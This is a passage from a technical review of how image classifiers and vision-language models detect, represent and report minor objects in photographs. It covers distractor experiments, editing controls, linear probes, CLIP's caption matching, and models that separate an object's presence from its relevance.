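Some larger changes in top-1 accuracy had nothing to do with faces. Accuracy fell 12.8 points for "Eskimo dog" and rose 16.9 points for "Siberian husky", although most photographs in both classes contain no people. The dogs look so alike that a network assigns one label or the other almost arbitrarily, and after retraining it happened to assign "Siberian husky" more often. Top-5 accuracy for both classes barely changed.

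The study shows that networks don't need incidental faces to classify photographs. It is weaker evidence that they ignore incidental people, because the bodies remained visible and the networks were fully trained on photographs with blurred faces. A network trained on clear faces and tested on blurred ones might lose more accuracy.

### Inserting distracting objects for multimodal models

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, ran a test much closer to the protest photograph. They started with 4,050 photographs from the nine broad classes that Xiao and colleagues had used, each with one clear subject. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, added between one and four objects to each while leaving the subject alone. The additions were of three kinds:

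- aligned objects, which go with the subject's class, such as a kennel beside a dog;
- conflicting objects, which go with another class, such as a birdcage beside a dog;
- irrelevant objects, which go with none of the nine: an umbrella, a clock, a TV or a suitcase.

People checked the 48,600 edits and had 367 redone. Four open multimodal large language models that write out their reasoning, including a version of Qwen3-VL, then chose which of the nine classes best described the main object. Conflicting objects clearly lowered accuracy, and more of them lowered it further. Aligned and irrelevant objects made little difference, even when there were four of them.

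This result supports the view that models use whatever accompanies a label less strongly than it appears to, because the models had to pick from nine classes. A model that answers "bird" has named something absent, but if it took the birdcage for the main object, it had no better option. A model that took the TV for the main object would have no obvious option and might fall back on "dog". In one example, a photograph of a ray with a tyre added, Qwen3-VL described both objects in its written reasoning, rated the tyre as more prominent, and chose "vehicle" as the closest class. It recognised the tyre but mistook it for the main object. Letting the models answer freely would show how many of the errors are of this kind.

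The size of the added object also affected accuracy. In a separate set of images, Bae and colleagues pasted in cut-out objects at three sizes. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points lower with large objects than with small ones, depending on the model, but all four models were still right at least 88% of the time. A preference for prominent objects predicts a drop, though one might have expected a larger one.

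The written reasoning gives some idea of what goes wrong. The researchers had a language model list the visual features mentioned in each response and sort them by object. Qwen3-VL was right more than 97% of the time when less than a fifth of the features belonged to added conflicting objects, and almost always wrong when more than half did. The words about the added objects seem to influence the answer, and not just reflect one the model was already heading towards, as when a model about to answer "vehicle" talks about tyres. Accuracy rose when the researchers blocked the final answer from drawing directly on those words.

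### Objects in unusual company

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, avoided editing photographs by generating whole scenes. Each of their 5,523 scenes has one chosen object and up to five companions, which are either usual or unusual for it. To decide which companions are usual, they measured how often two classes appear together in COCO, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

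NPMI(*a*, *b*) = ln[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] / −ln *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of photographs that contain *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs contain a dog, 40 contain a frisbee and 20 contain both. If the two appeared independently, 2 photographs would be expected to contain both, so the ratio in the numerator is 10 and NPMI is 2.30 / 3.91 = 0.59. NPMI is 0 for classes that appear together as often as chance predicts, and it approaches −1 for classes that almost never appear together.

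The table gives results for two models trained on COCO: a DINOv3 classifier that reports every class it finds, scored by F1, and the Co-DINO detector, scored by average precision. Scenes with no companions differ only in their backgrounds.

| Model | Type of scene | No companions | Four companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Usual | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| DINOv3 | Unusual | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| Co-DINO | Usual | 90.8 | 85.5 |
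| Co-DINO | Unusual | 87.9 | 77.3 |

DINOv3's score fell by less than 3 points when an object appeared with four usual companions, but by 44 when the four were unusual, so clutter alone does not explain the larger drop. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which counts a class as reported only if its output is above 0.5. An unexpected neighbour could push an object's output just below 0.5 without the model having missed the object entirely. The effect varies a lot between models. Grounding DINO, before the group did any training of it on COCO, averaged 93.3 on usual scenes and 90.9 on unusual ones. The multimodal language model LLaVA-OneVision showed smaller gaps that did not grow with the number of companions.

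These scenes show that the other objects in an image can greatly affect whether a model recognizes a given object, at least for some models. They don't test whether a model can pick out the subject, because no photographer meant any of the objects to be the main one.

### Traces left by an edit

Pasting in or erasing an object changes more than the object itself. A pasted dog may have hard edges or the wrong lighting, and an erased one may leave a smudge or a shadow. The edited scene may also be one that rarely occurs. If the classifier's prediction changes, any of these could be the cause.

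*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows that blacking out parts of a photograph can be a badly misleading way to test what affects its label. When small squares of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of squares. It made mistakes even when the squares covered the least important parts of the image. Over many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as mazes and cartons. Anyone who blacked out a dog's owner to see whether the owner affects the label "dog" would therefore mostly measure the effect of the black squares.

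Filling the removed area with grey can also affect the result. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found that, in models that retrieve similar images, an object with its surroundings greyed out could become more similar to other objects on plain backgrounds than to objects of its own kind. Modern editing tools fill the gap more convincingly, but *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) links even plausible-looking repairs to changes in the captions that models write.

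Transformers process an image in patches, so a researcher can delete an object more cleanly by leaving patches out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one when patches were left out. The outline of the gap may still reveal the object's shape, and any shadow it cast elsewhere in the picture remains.

Another control is a placebo edit, which erases a patch of plain background as large as the object. If the prediction changes as much as it did when the object was erased, the editing itself caused the change. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) used this control in a study of how models read text in photographs. Editing random boxes that matched the text in number, area and shape lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 points. The irrelevant objects in the experiment by Bae and colleagues serve as a similar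 control. The same editor inserted both the irrelevant and the conflicting objects, presumably leaving similar traces, but the irrelevant ones barely changed accuracy. The drop with conflicting objects must therefore have more to do with what the objects were than with the editing.

Repeating the experiment with a different editor also helps, since two editors are unlikely to leave the same marks. When Wen and colleagues did this, the differences they had found between models and people remained. Shetty and colleagues point out that erasing an object usually affected only a few classes, whereas a general reaction to repaired pixels should have affected nearly all of them.

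Erasing an object can also leave traces of it in the photograph, which a placebo edit can't detect. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) checked 100 COCO photographs from which all labelled examples of an object had been erased, and a detector still found the object in 20. A model that answers "yes, there is a dog" because the dog's shadow remains is using good evidence, but the experiment counts this as relying on context. Dropping those 20 photographs lowered the average measure of context reliance across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, about a sixth, and left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. Such traces could also have inflated the "mouse" result from 2018, though they would have to be very common to explain a 90% failure rate.

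People can serve as the control for unlikely scenes. Gairola and colleagues asked people to list everything they saw in 100 generated scenes with a single object and 100 with objects that never appear together in COCO. People named the chosen object in 98.3% of the single-object scenes and 97.3% of the unlikely ones, while DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The objects were therefore clear enough for people to recognise, but the images may still have flaws that affect only a network.

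Unedited photographs have no such flaws. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, had GPT-4 suggest things that often accompany an object, then used a detector to find the photographs where each was most and least evident. GPT-4o-mini recognised COCO objects 88.0% of the time when the most influential companion was present and 67.6% when it was absent. In photographs that did not contain the object, false reports of it were 26 times as common when the companion was present. Choosing the most influential of up to 32 candidates exaggerates the gap somewhat, and photographs without the companion may differ in other ways, for instance by showing the object smaller or from an odd angle. Similarly, Shetty and colleagues found that their segmentation model marked out sidewalks much less accurately on real streets without cars, but those streets may also have been unusual in other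 ways.

### An experiment that could separate the views

Physically removing an object between two photographs avoids both the traces that editing leaves and the changes of scene found in other unedited photographs. *ObjectDrop* (2024) describes 2,500 pairs taken this way, with the camera and lighting held as steady as possible. The pairs were made to train an image editor, but pairs like these would also suit a test of classifiers, because the object's shadow and reflection disappear with it.

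For the protest, a photographer would record that the march is the subject, then take the same view with and without a whippet, placing the dog close to the camera in some shots and far away in others. The subject has to be recorded because the picture alone doesn't always make it clear. *SADL* (2026), a test of how well models find distracting objects, points out that in a photograph of a woman and a dog, the same object may be a distraction if the woman is the subject and essential if the dog is. The photographer would also replace the whippet with a suitcase of about the same size, to see whether the kind of object affects the classifier's output.

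If the classifier scores each object independently, adding the whippet should raise the score for "whippet" and leave the score for "placard" unchanged. If it favours the most prominent object, only an object close to the camera should displace "placard" as the top label, and a suitcase should do so about as effectively as a dog. If it relies on which objects usually appear together, even a whippet far from the camera should change the score for "placard", and a suitcase should change it by a different amount.

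Training two classifiers would make the test much stronger. One would be trained on photographs in which dogs often appear with placards, and the other on photographs in which they almost never do, with everything else as similar as possible. Both would then be tested on the same pairs of photographs. If the whippet raised the score for "placard" in one classifier and lowered it in the other, the cause would have to be how often dogs appeared with placards in training, since the test pictures would be identical. The comparison would also work with edited photographs, provided that several training runs of each kind gave the same result, because both classifiers would be tested on pictures with the same traces of editing.

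## Whether minor objects are lost inside the model or kept but not reported

If a classifier outputs "placard" whether or not the whippet is in the picture, it may have discarded information about the dog, or it may have kept that information and ranked "whippet" lower. Experiments that add or erase objects often can't distinguish these cases because they mostly measure the final output. If "whippet" ranks second among 1,000 classes, the model clearly kept some information about the dog, but if it ranks 400th, one has to look inside the model to find out.

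The dog can be lost when software shrinks the photograph to fit the encoder, in the vectors for individual patches, in the summary token (the vector for the whole image, such as CLIP's class token), or in the comparison between the summary and the class names.

### Why the difference matters

A photo archive that uses CLIP for search usually stores one summary vector per photograph and compares it with the vector of the user's query. If the protest photograph's vector contains no information about the dog, no wording of the query will find it, and the archive has to process its photographs again. If that information is present but matches the word "whippet" badly, changing how the software handles queries may be enough.

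Even a summary that keeps everything can do badly in search. If a vector is an equal blend of *k* objects whose vectors are at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity to each is 1/√*k*, which is 1 for one object, 0.71 for two and 0.35 for eight. A search for "whippet" will then rank a portrait of a whippet far above the protest, although the protest's vector contains the whippet too. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a decline of this kind in CLIP. Beyond six to eight objects, the image's vector was about as far from the objects' names as the vectors of random noise were.

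The same distinction affects how much work it takes to adapt a model. Someone who wants to find dogs in street photographs can train a small classifier on the stored vectors if these contain information about the dogs, but otherwise needs the patch vectors or a different encoder. The distinction also limits what one can claim about a model's attention, because a model that never reports bystanders may still represent them in enough detail for another program to find them.

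### Linear probes

The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in 2016 to follow how well the classes separate from layer to layer, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) recounts. To test for dogs, a researcher computes the vector **h** of each photograph, records whether the photograph contains a dog, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

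*p*(dog) = sigmoid(**w** · **h** + *b*)

is high for photographs with dogs and low for the rest. The result that counts is the accuracy on photographs that the probe has not seen.

Suppose the protest photograph has the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0), where the first number reflects the placards and the second the dog. A probe with weights (0, 10, 0) and *b* = −2 gives it a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Without the dog, the second number is 0, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The placards don't affect the score, however large the first number is, because its weight is 0.

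A successful probe shows that the model contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect a lead or a kennel instead of the dog, unless the researcher has made sure that those objects don't predict whether a dog is present.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a further difficulty. A wide enough network with random weights computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, probes on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units.

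They therefore also reversed the prediction to measure how much of the variation in the network's vectors the hidden quantities could predict. The share was about 20% for the untrained network and 99% for a trained one. They applied this and related tests to versions of DINOv3, DINOv2, DeiT and CLIP and found more structure than in a random network, but the quantities they probed for did not dominate the vectors. A probe could thus find the whippet in a vector that is mostly about other things, which is enough to build a dog detector but doesn't show that the dog plays a large part in the model's representation.

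A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the probe may have had too few examples. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, including SigLIP 2, and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure what score chance alone would produce. Where a probe did no better than chance, the paper concludes only that its probes recovered little, not that the information was absent.

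### What the summary token keeps

Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, used probes to compare main and minor objects. They built six sets of COCO photographs, with 16,288 images in total. Each photograph in a set contains one of two primary objects, such as a cat or a dog, and one of four secondary objects, such as a bench, chair, couch or bed. They made all combinations equally common within a set, so that a probe could not guess the secondary object from the primary one.

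They then trained probes on vectors from nine encoders. Some probes received the summary token, and others received the average of the vectors for patches on the object, which the researchers located using COCO's outlines. For BLIP, which can write captions, they also separated objects its caption mentioned from those it left out. Three of the six sets had enough images for this comparison.

| Object | Vector | Mentioned in caption | Not mentioned |
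|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Summary token | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Primary | Object's patches | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Secondary | Summary token | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Secondary | Object's patches | 0.99 | 0.82 |

BLIP's summary token usually retains enough information to identify a secondary object that the caption omits, at least well enough to tell a couch from a bed. The probe identifies these objects correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options.

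Khajuria and colleagues conclude that the summary token loses the most accuracy when a caption omits an object. Accuracy for primary objects does fall more for the summary token (13 points) than for the patches (6 points), but for secondary objects it falls by 17 points for both. Much of the difficulty must therefore arise before the summary, perhaps because the objects that captions omit tend to be small, blurred or partly hidden.

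A comparison on CLIP gives a better idea of where minor objects are lost. CLIP correctly identified the secondary object 57% of the time when it compared the image with four class names. A probe on the summary token reached 65%, and one on the object's patches reached 77%. About 8 points of the shortfall therefore come from information that is in the summary token but that the comparison with names misses, and another 12 from information that is in the patches but not readable from the summary token. The 12-point figure is probably too high for practical purposes, because the probe used outlines to locate the object, and a search engine wouldn't have those outlines.

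The larger version of CLIP was an exception because its summary token did better than its patches. From that token alone, a probe identified the combination of primary and secondary object 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The lowest result, 49%, was for a transformer trained to classify images with single labels, though a probe could still identify primary objects from its patches 93% of the time and secondary ones 80%. This fits the training, since a network can produce one label without carrying a second object into its summary, though the object evidently remains in the patches.

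The loss can be concentrated near the end of the network. In the larger BLIP, accuracy on secondary objects fell from 87% to 73% over the last few layers. Researchers who probe only the final layer may therefore conclude that a model never represented an object that it represented quite well a few layers earlier.

Abbasi and colleagues found much larger losses in rendered scenes where one object was bigger than the rest. With two objects per scene, linear classifiers trained on the summary vectors of eight models, including SigLIP, identified the large object almost every time but the small one only 26–42% of the time. Guessing among the 72 kinds of object would be right about 1.4% of the time, so the vectors did keep a little information about the small object.

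Some of that weakness may come from the probes. On a companion set of simple shapes, the classifiers identified small objects at most 21% of the time in two-shape scenes, but 36–59% of the time in three-shape scenes. An extra shape should not make an object easier to recognise, so it is more likely that there were too few two-shape images to train the probes properly.

### Information that doesn't match the words

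In the example above, a probe could detect the dog from the second number in the photograph's vector, (0.9, 0.4, 0). If CLIP's text encoder represents "dog" as (0, 0, 1), the dot product of the two vectors is 0, so a search for "dog" misses the photograph. A matrix that moves the third number of the text vector into second place turns it into (0, 1, 0), which raises the dot product to 0.4 without changing the photograph's vector.

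Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue that much of CLIP's trouble with several objects is of this kind. They tested whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects. Given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, for example, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. In synthetic scenes of simple shapes, it chose correctly 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

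Yet the image vectors did contain information about each shape's colour. The researchers trained a probe for each shape to predict its colour, and tested it on pairings of colour and shape that were absent from its training data. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 in crowded scenes. Guessing among the eight colours would give 0.12.

Another of their tests resembles the search for an incidental object. Every scene contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half the scenes also contained one red sphere. Both kinds of scene therefore had red things, green things, cubes and spheres, so telling them apart required knowing which color went with which shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors told them apart more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the images with captions gave chance results. A linear classifier on a CLIP with random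 weights also performed at chance, so it is unlikely that the first classifier succeeded only because the vectors had many dimensions.

The researchers then kept CLIP fixed and trained a single matrix **A**, scoring each image-caption pair by **x** · **At** instead of **x** · **t**, where **x** is the image vector and **t** the text vector. They included captions with swapped colours in the training data and trained the matrix to give these lower scores. Accuracy in choosing between captions rose from 58% to 95%.

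This is strong evidence that matching was the main problem in scenes with two simple shapes. Matching can't explain the decline from 0.9 to 0.6, because the probes read the image vectors directly, without using any text. In crowded scenes, the vectors become less informative or at least harder to read.

The gains were also smaller on real photographs. The share of COCO images for which the correct caption ranked first rose from 30% to 41% when the matrix was trained on COCO, but only to 34% when it was trained on another collection. The second figure better estimates the effect of misalignment alone, since a matrix trained on COCO can also adapt to the style of COCO's captions. A photo archive could get even a modest gain with little work, because its stored image vectors would stay the same, but accuracy on photographs of single objects would fall slightly.

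The result also affects how to read the evidence on CLIP's centre bias. When Chew and colleagues rewrote CLIP's image vector as a weighted sum of word vectors, "dog" dropped off the list once the dog was at the edge of the image. Their method penalises every weight to keep the list short. If the word vectors were at right angles to each other, a word's weight would be its match with the image minus a constant λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a word with a match of 0.15 would get a weight of zero. The image vector might also encode the dog in a different direction from the vector for the word "dog". The word's absence from the list is therefore evidence that CLIP doesn't report the dog, but a probe would better test whether the image vector has lost it.

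### Models that answer in text

Multimodal large language models add another stage at which information can go unused, because the language model has to interpret the encoder's vectors. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with direct readouts of their encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The full models did far worse than the readouts, often close to chance. Probes recovered the information about as well from every layer of the language model as from the encoder, so it was not lost along the way. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the language model not using the visual information available to it.

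*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports something similar for six models, including Qwen models. On 83 examples where altering the image had hardly affected Qwen3-VL's answer, probes on each model's own encoder distinguished altered from original images with 72–79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although the models' answers rarely changed. The probes were far from perfect, and they only had to detect that something had changed, which is easier than naming it because an encoder can register an edit without representing the object that the edit removed.

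The two studies show that a multimodal model's failure to mention the whippet is weak evidence that its encoder missed it, though neither study tests incidental objects directly.

### Recovering minor objects from crops

One way to get a model to name minor objects is to show it parts of the photograph. Chen and colleagues do this in the first stage of their method for overcoming CLIP's preference for the most iconic object:

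1. CLIP gives each class a probability for the whole image. The inverse of the sigmoid function, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), converts each probability into a score *z*.
2. Software takes 20 random crops, and CLIP scores every class on each of them.
3. After each crop, the score of every class becomes the larger of its current value and the crop's score minus 0.1.

Suppose CLIP gives "placard" a probability of 0.90 and "whippet" 0.05 on the whole protest photograph. These correspond to scores of 2.20 and −2.94. In a crop that contains mostly the dog, "whippet" gets 0.80 and "placard" 0.10, or scores of 1.39 and −2.20. The score for "whippet" rises to the larger of −2.94 and 1.29, while "placard" keeps its 2.20. Converted back, the probabilities are 0.78 for "whippet" and 0.90 for "placard". They add up to more than 1, so a high probability for one class no longer requires a low one for the other.

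On MS-COCO, the merged scores raised mean average precision from 64.9% to 70.6%. The gain was smaller, 3.2 to 3.7 points, on two versions of PASCAL VOC, whose images have 1.4 labels on average, compared with 2.9 for MS-COCO. The smaller gain fits the idea that the crops help by bringing out additional objects, but scores on PASCAL VOC also had less room to rise.

A weakness of the rule is that a high score from a single crop is enough to satisfy it. If each crop had a 2% chance of producing a false "umbrella", the chance of at least one in 20 crops would be 33%. Subtracting 0.1 does little to prevent this, since it lowers a probability of 0.80 only to 0.78.

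The success of the crops doesn't show that the whole-image vector contained information about the dog. A crop is a new input in which the dog is larger and has fewer other objects around it, and it may contain detail that the encoder never received from the whole image. For example, if a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 224 pixels for the encoder, a dog 200 pixels across becomes only 11 pixels across, which is less than one patch if the patches are 16 pixels wide. In a crop 800 pixels wide, shrunk to the same size, the dog is 56 pixels across.

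Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) state formally in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that enlarging an image that software has already shrunk adds no information about the objects in it, whereas a crop from the original can restore what the shrinking removed. They sent about 187,000 requests to 12 multimodal models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, mostly asking them to find every copy of a given symbol or object. When the targets were under 1.5 patches across, splitting the image without shrinking any part of it raised the share of targets found by 0.10 to 0.46 on average.

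Size wasn't the only cause of misses. Packing eight tiles of a drawing into one request at an unchanged scale lowered the share of symbols that GPT-5.6 found from 0.77 to 0.47. The model received the same pixels for each symbol but had more to search through at once. So a model may fail to report a dog in a crowded picture even when it receives the dog in full detail.

Taking the crops from the shrunken image instead of the original could separate these causes, because the crops would then contain no new detail. If the model recognised the dog in such a crop, it must have received enough information the first time and failed to use it. A probe would still be needed to test whether that information reached the summary vector.

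### What heat maps can add

Attention heat maps, such as those Chew and colleagues made for CLIP, can suggest where in the model to look for the loss of a minor object. If the summary token attends little to an object that other patches attend to, those other patches are worth probing, but the map doesn't show what information the attention carried.

The total attention on an object is also easy to misread because it depends on the object's size. Abbasi and colleagues added up the attention on each object and found more on the large ones. An object that covers nine times as many patches would receive nine times as much attention even if every patch received the same amount.

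A model can also attend to an object without using it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of multimodal models attended more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong. Conversely, *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which patch vectors influence a model's answers and found that many lie outside the object in question.

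This is possible because patches exchange information as they pass through the network. In experiments by Khajuria and colleagues, probes identified the primary object from the secondary object's patches 89% of the time, so the vectors of a couch often reveal whether there is a cat or a dog in the room. A map that is dark over the whippet shows that the summary token drew little from those patches directly, but information about the whippet may still have reached the token through the surrounding street patches.

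## Whether a model can be taught which objects matter in a photograph

A model often encodes information about a minor object even when its output omits that object. In principle, one model could therefore detect a dog and separately predict whether the dog matters in the photograph. Developers would need to train it on examples of what people consider important, which requires a way to measure importance.

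### What viewers name first

*Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (Spain and Perona, 2008) defined an object's importance in an image as the probability that a viewer will mention it first. The study used 97 photographs by Stephen Shore, from his visual diary of travels in North America in the 1970s and 1980s. For each photograph, 25 people on Mechanical Turk listed ten objects. Two people's lists for the same photograph usually shared only about two thirds of their objects, and the order varied widely.

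Counting first mentions would be the obvious way to estimate importance, but it wastes most of the data. An object with an importance of 0.01 would probably not come first on any of 25 lists. Spain and Perona therefore treated each list as a series of draws from an urn, in which every object is a ball and more important objects are bigger balls. A viewer draws one ball after another without putting any back. If πᵢ is the importance of object *i*, the probability that it comes next is

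*p*(*i* comes next) = πᵢ / (1 − the total importance of the objects already named)

Suppose the placards in the protest photograph have an importance of 0.5, the crowd 0.3 and the whippet 0.05, with 0.15 spread over everything else. The probability that a list begins with placards, crowd and whippet, in that order, is 0.5 × (0.3/0.5) × (0.05/0.2) = 0.075. Spain and Perona searched for the importance values (π) that made the full set of 25 lists most probable, so mentions after first place also counted towards an object's estimate.

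The model failed on many photographs with a strong central object, because 10–30% of viewers never mentioned that object. Spain and Perona suspected that some people skipped it because it was so obvious. Their "forgetful" version of the urn allows for this by also subtracting the importance of the most important unmentioned object from the denominator. If a viewer leaves out the placards and starts with the crowd, the probability of that start is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 instead of 0.3, so the omission lowers the placards' estimated importance less. In simulations, this version recovered the true importances better when viewers sometimes skipped the first object, and equally well when they didn't.

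Spain and Perona then tried to predict importance from hand-drawn outlines of objects, without telling the program what any object was. From 30 measurements, their procedure first picked the object's distance from the centre of the image. It also picked several measures of saliency, meaning how much each part of the image stands out in simple features such as colour and contrast. The top objects in their ranking by predicted importance accounted for more of the measured importance than the top objects in a ranking by total saliency, but less than people's own lists did. Ranking by total saliency was still much better than chance.

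*Modeling and Predicting Object Attention in Natural Scenes* (Spain, 2011) used a larger set of objects and found that position and size were particularly informative and that a popular measure of saliency was uninformative. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an object's total saliency is summed over its area and so partly measures its size.

A classifier that favours large, central objects therefore uses cues that predict what people mention. But these cues can't distinguish a fire hydrant from a rubbish bin of the same size in the same place, and in one of Shore's photographs a fire hydrant mattered more to people than the program predicted.

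In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg, Berg and colleagues (2012) used what people describe as a proxy for importance. Besides composition, such as size and location, they considered the category of the object or scene and how likely an object is to have a given attribute or appear in a given scene. For example, a horse in a kitchen and a horse in a field could be equally large and central, but a horse is less likely to appear in a kitchen. They also built models to predict what people would mention, some using known image contents and others using the output of recognition systems. The second kind is limited by recognition errors, because a model can't rate the importance of a whippet if the whippet has been mistaken for a bag.

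### Predicting presence and relevance separately

Captions and tags are plentiful and show what people find worth mentioning, but they don't reliably record what is in a photograph. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared the captions of COCO photographs with the dataset's object labels. The most under-reported kind of object appeared in captions about half as often as in photographs. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized. People also leave out what is typical, so they might mention that a scooter is yellow but not that a banana is.

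A classifier trained on captions in the usual way learns to predict mentions. It would learn to give "dog" a low probability for the protest photograph, although the dog is plainly visible. Misra and colleagues instead split the prediction into two factors:

*h*(*y* | *I*) = Σⱼ *r*(*y* | *z* = *j*, *I*) *v*(*z* = *j* | *I*)

The symbols have these meanings for the word "dog":

- *I* is the image.
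- *y* is 1 if the caption or tags mention a dog and 0 if they don't. The training data include *y*.
- *z* is 1 if a dog is present and 0 if not. The training data don't include *z*.
- *v* is the presence classifier, which gives the probability of each value of *z*.
- *r* is the relevance classifier, which gives the probability of a mention if a dog is present (*j* = 1) and if it is absent (*j* = 0).
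- *h* is the resulting probability of a mention, summed over both possibilities.

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to the protest photograph containing a dog. It also estimates a 10% chance that a person would mention the dog if it is there (its relevance), and a 1% chance that a person would mention a dog if there isn't one. The probability of a mention is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.096. For a portrait of a whippet, the presence probability might be 0.98 and the relevance 0.95, which gives a 0.93 probability of a mention. A mention is far more likely for the portrait, even though the presence probabilities are nearly the same.

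If the caption of the protest photograph doesn't mention the dog, the loss for the model with the relevance factor is −ln(1 − 0.096), or 0.10. An ordinary classifier that gave "dog" a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 3.0 on the same photograph, so training would push that probability down. The relevance factor lets the model assign a high probability to the dog being there and still predict that the caption is unlikely to mention it.

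One network computes both factors. In the main version, it gives each word a probability *p*ₖ for each region *k* in a 12 × 12 grid of overlapping regions, then combines the 144 probabilities by the rule *v* = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ₖ). A single region that clearly shows a dog makes *v* high, even if it is at the edge of the picture. To compute relevance, the model averages the network's features over the whole grid and uses them to compute four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each combination of present or absent and mentioned or unmentioned. If "present and mentioned" has a probability of 0.05 and "present and unmentioned" has a probability of 0.45, the relevance of a dog that is present is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10.

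### Gains on MS-COCO and Flickr

Misra and colleagues trained the model on the captions of about 80,000 COCO images, using the 1,000 most common words, which include verbs and adjectives as well as names of objects. They also trained it on 75,000 Flickr photographs with the 1,000 most common tags. The baseline was the same kind of network without the split. All scores are mean average precision.

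| Test | Baseline | Presence (*v*) | Mention (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in COCO captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Objects actually present in COCO images, 73 classes | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Tags on Flickr photographs | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

Extra parameters don't explain the gains. A baseline with as many parameters as the split model scored 33.8 on COCO captions and 4.5 on Flickr.

The Flickr score almost doubled, but that test measures how well the model predicts the tags people chose, so the gain doesn't show that the model became twice as good at finding objects. Only the middle row of the table measures how well the model detects which objects are present. In that row, the split model gained 3.1 points, about a quarter of the gap to a model trained on the true object labels, which scored 76.3.

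The middle row also shows that the presence output was only 0.3 points better than the mention output at predicting which objects were present. One might expect a larger difference if the model had separated the two factors cleanly. Misra and colleagues point out that the labels for these 73 classes are less noisy, at least for large objects, than those for the full set of 1,000 words. A sharper test would use only photographs in which an object is present but no caption mentions it, and check whether *v* is high and *h* is low.

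Their examples suggest that the model does this at least sometimes. When it was confident that a photograph contained a fence, it gave a low probability that the fence would be mentioned if it was at a football match, and a high probability if it stood between a bear and a person. The second fence matters to what is happening, though both are background objects in a sense.

### What makes the two factors separable

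The training labels record only whether someone mentioned the dog. If people never mention absent dogs, the probability of a mention is *r* × *v*, and the loss is identical for every pair of factors with the same product. A presence of 0.95 with a relevance of 0.10 gives 0.095, and so does a presence of 0.10 with a relevance of 0.95. The model could even set relevance to 1 for every image and presence to the probability of a mention, or the reverse.

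Using the same relevance for every photograph of a dog can't distinguish a dog at a protest from a dog in a portrait, though it would make presence easy to calculate. In photographs where a dog is certainly present, the probability of a mention would equal the relevance. If that value were 0.4, a photograph with a mention probability of 0.2 would have a 0.5 probability of containing a dog. When Misra and colleagues kept relevance fixed for each word, scores on COCO captions hardly improved, reaching 34.2 for presence and 34.3 for mentions from a baseline of 34.0.

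When relevance varies between images, separating it from presence has to come from how they built and trained the model. For the first two of four passes through the data, they fixed the relevance factor so that presence and mention were the same. The presence classifier therefore began as an ordinary predictor of mentions, so it could not start by predicting that every object is present in every image.

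The grid probably helps too. A dog at a protest looks much like other dogs, so lowering its region's score would also lower the scores of similar regions in photographs whose captions mention a dog. Relevance depends on the whole photograph, so it is easier for the model to lower. But the grid can't be the only reason for the gains, because a simpler version without it also improved on its baseline, from 29.0 to 32.0.

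None of this guarantees that *v* represents presence and *r* represents relevance. If captions always omitted dogs at protests, a presence classifier that had learned to ignore dogs near placards would fit the captions just as well as one that detected every dog.

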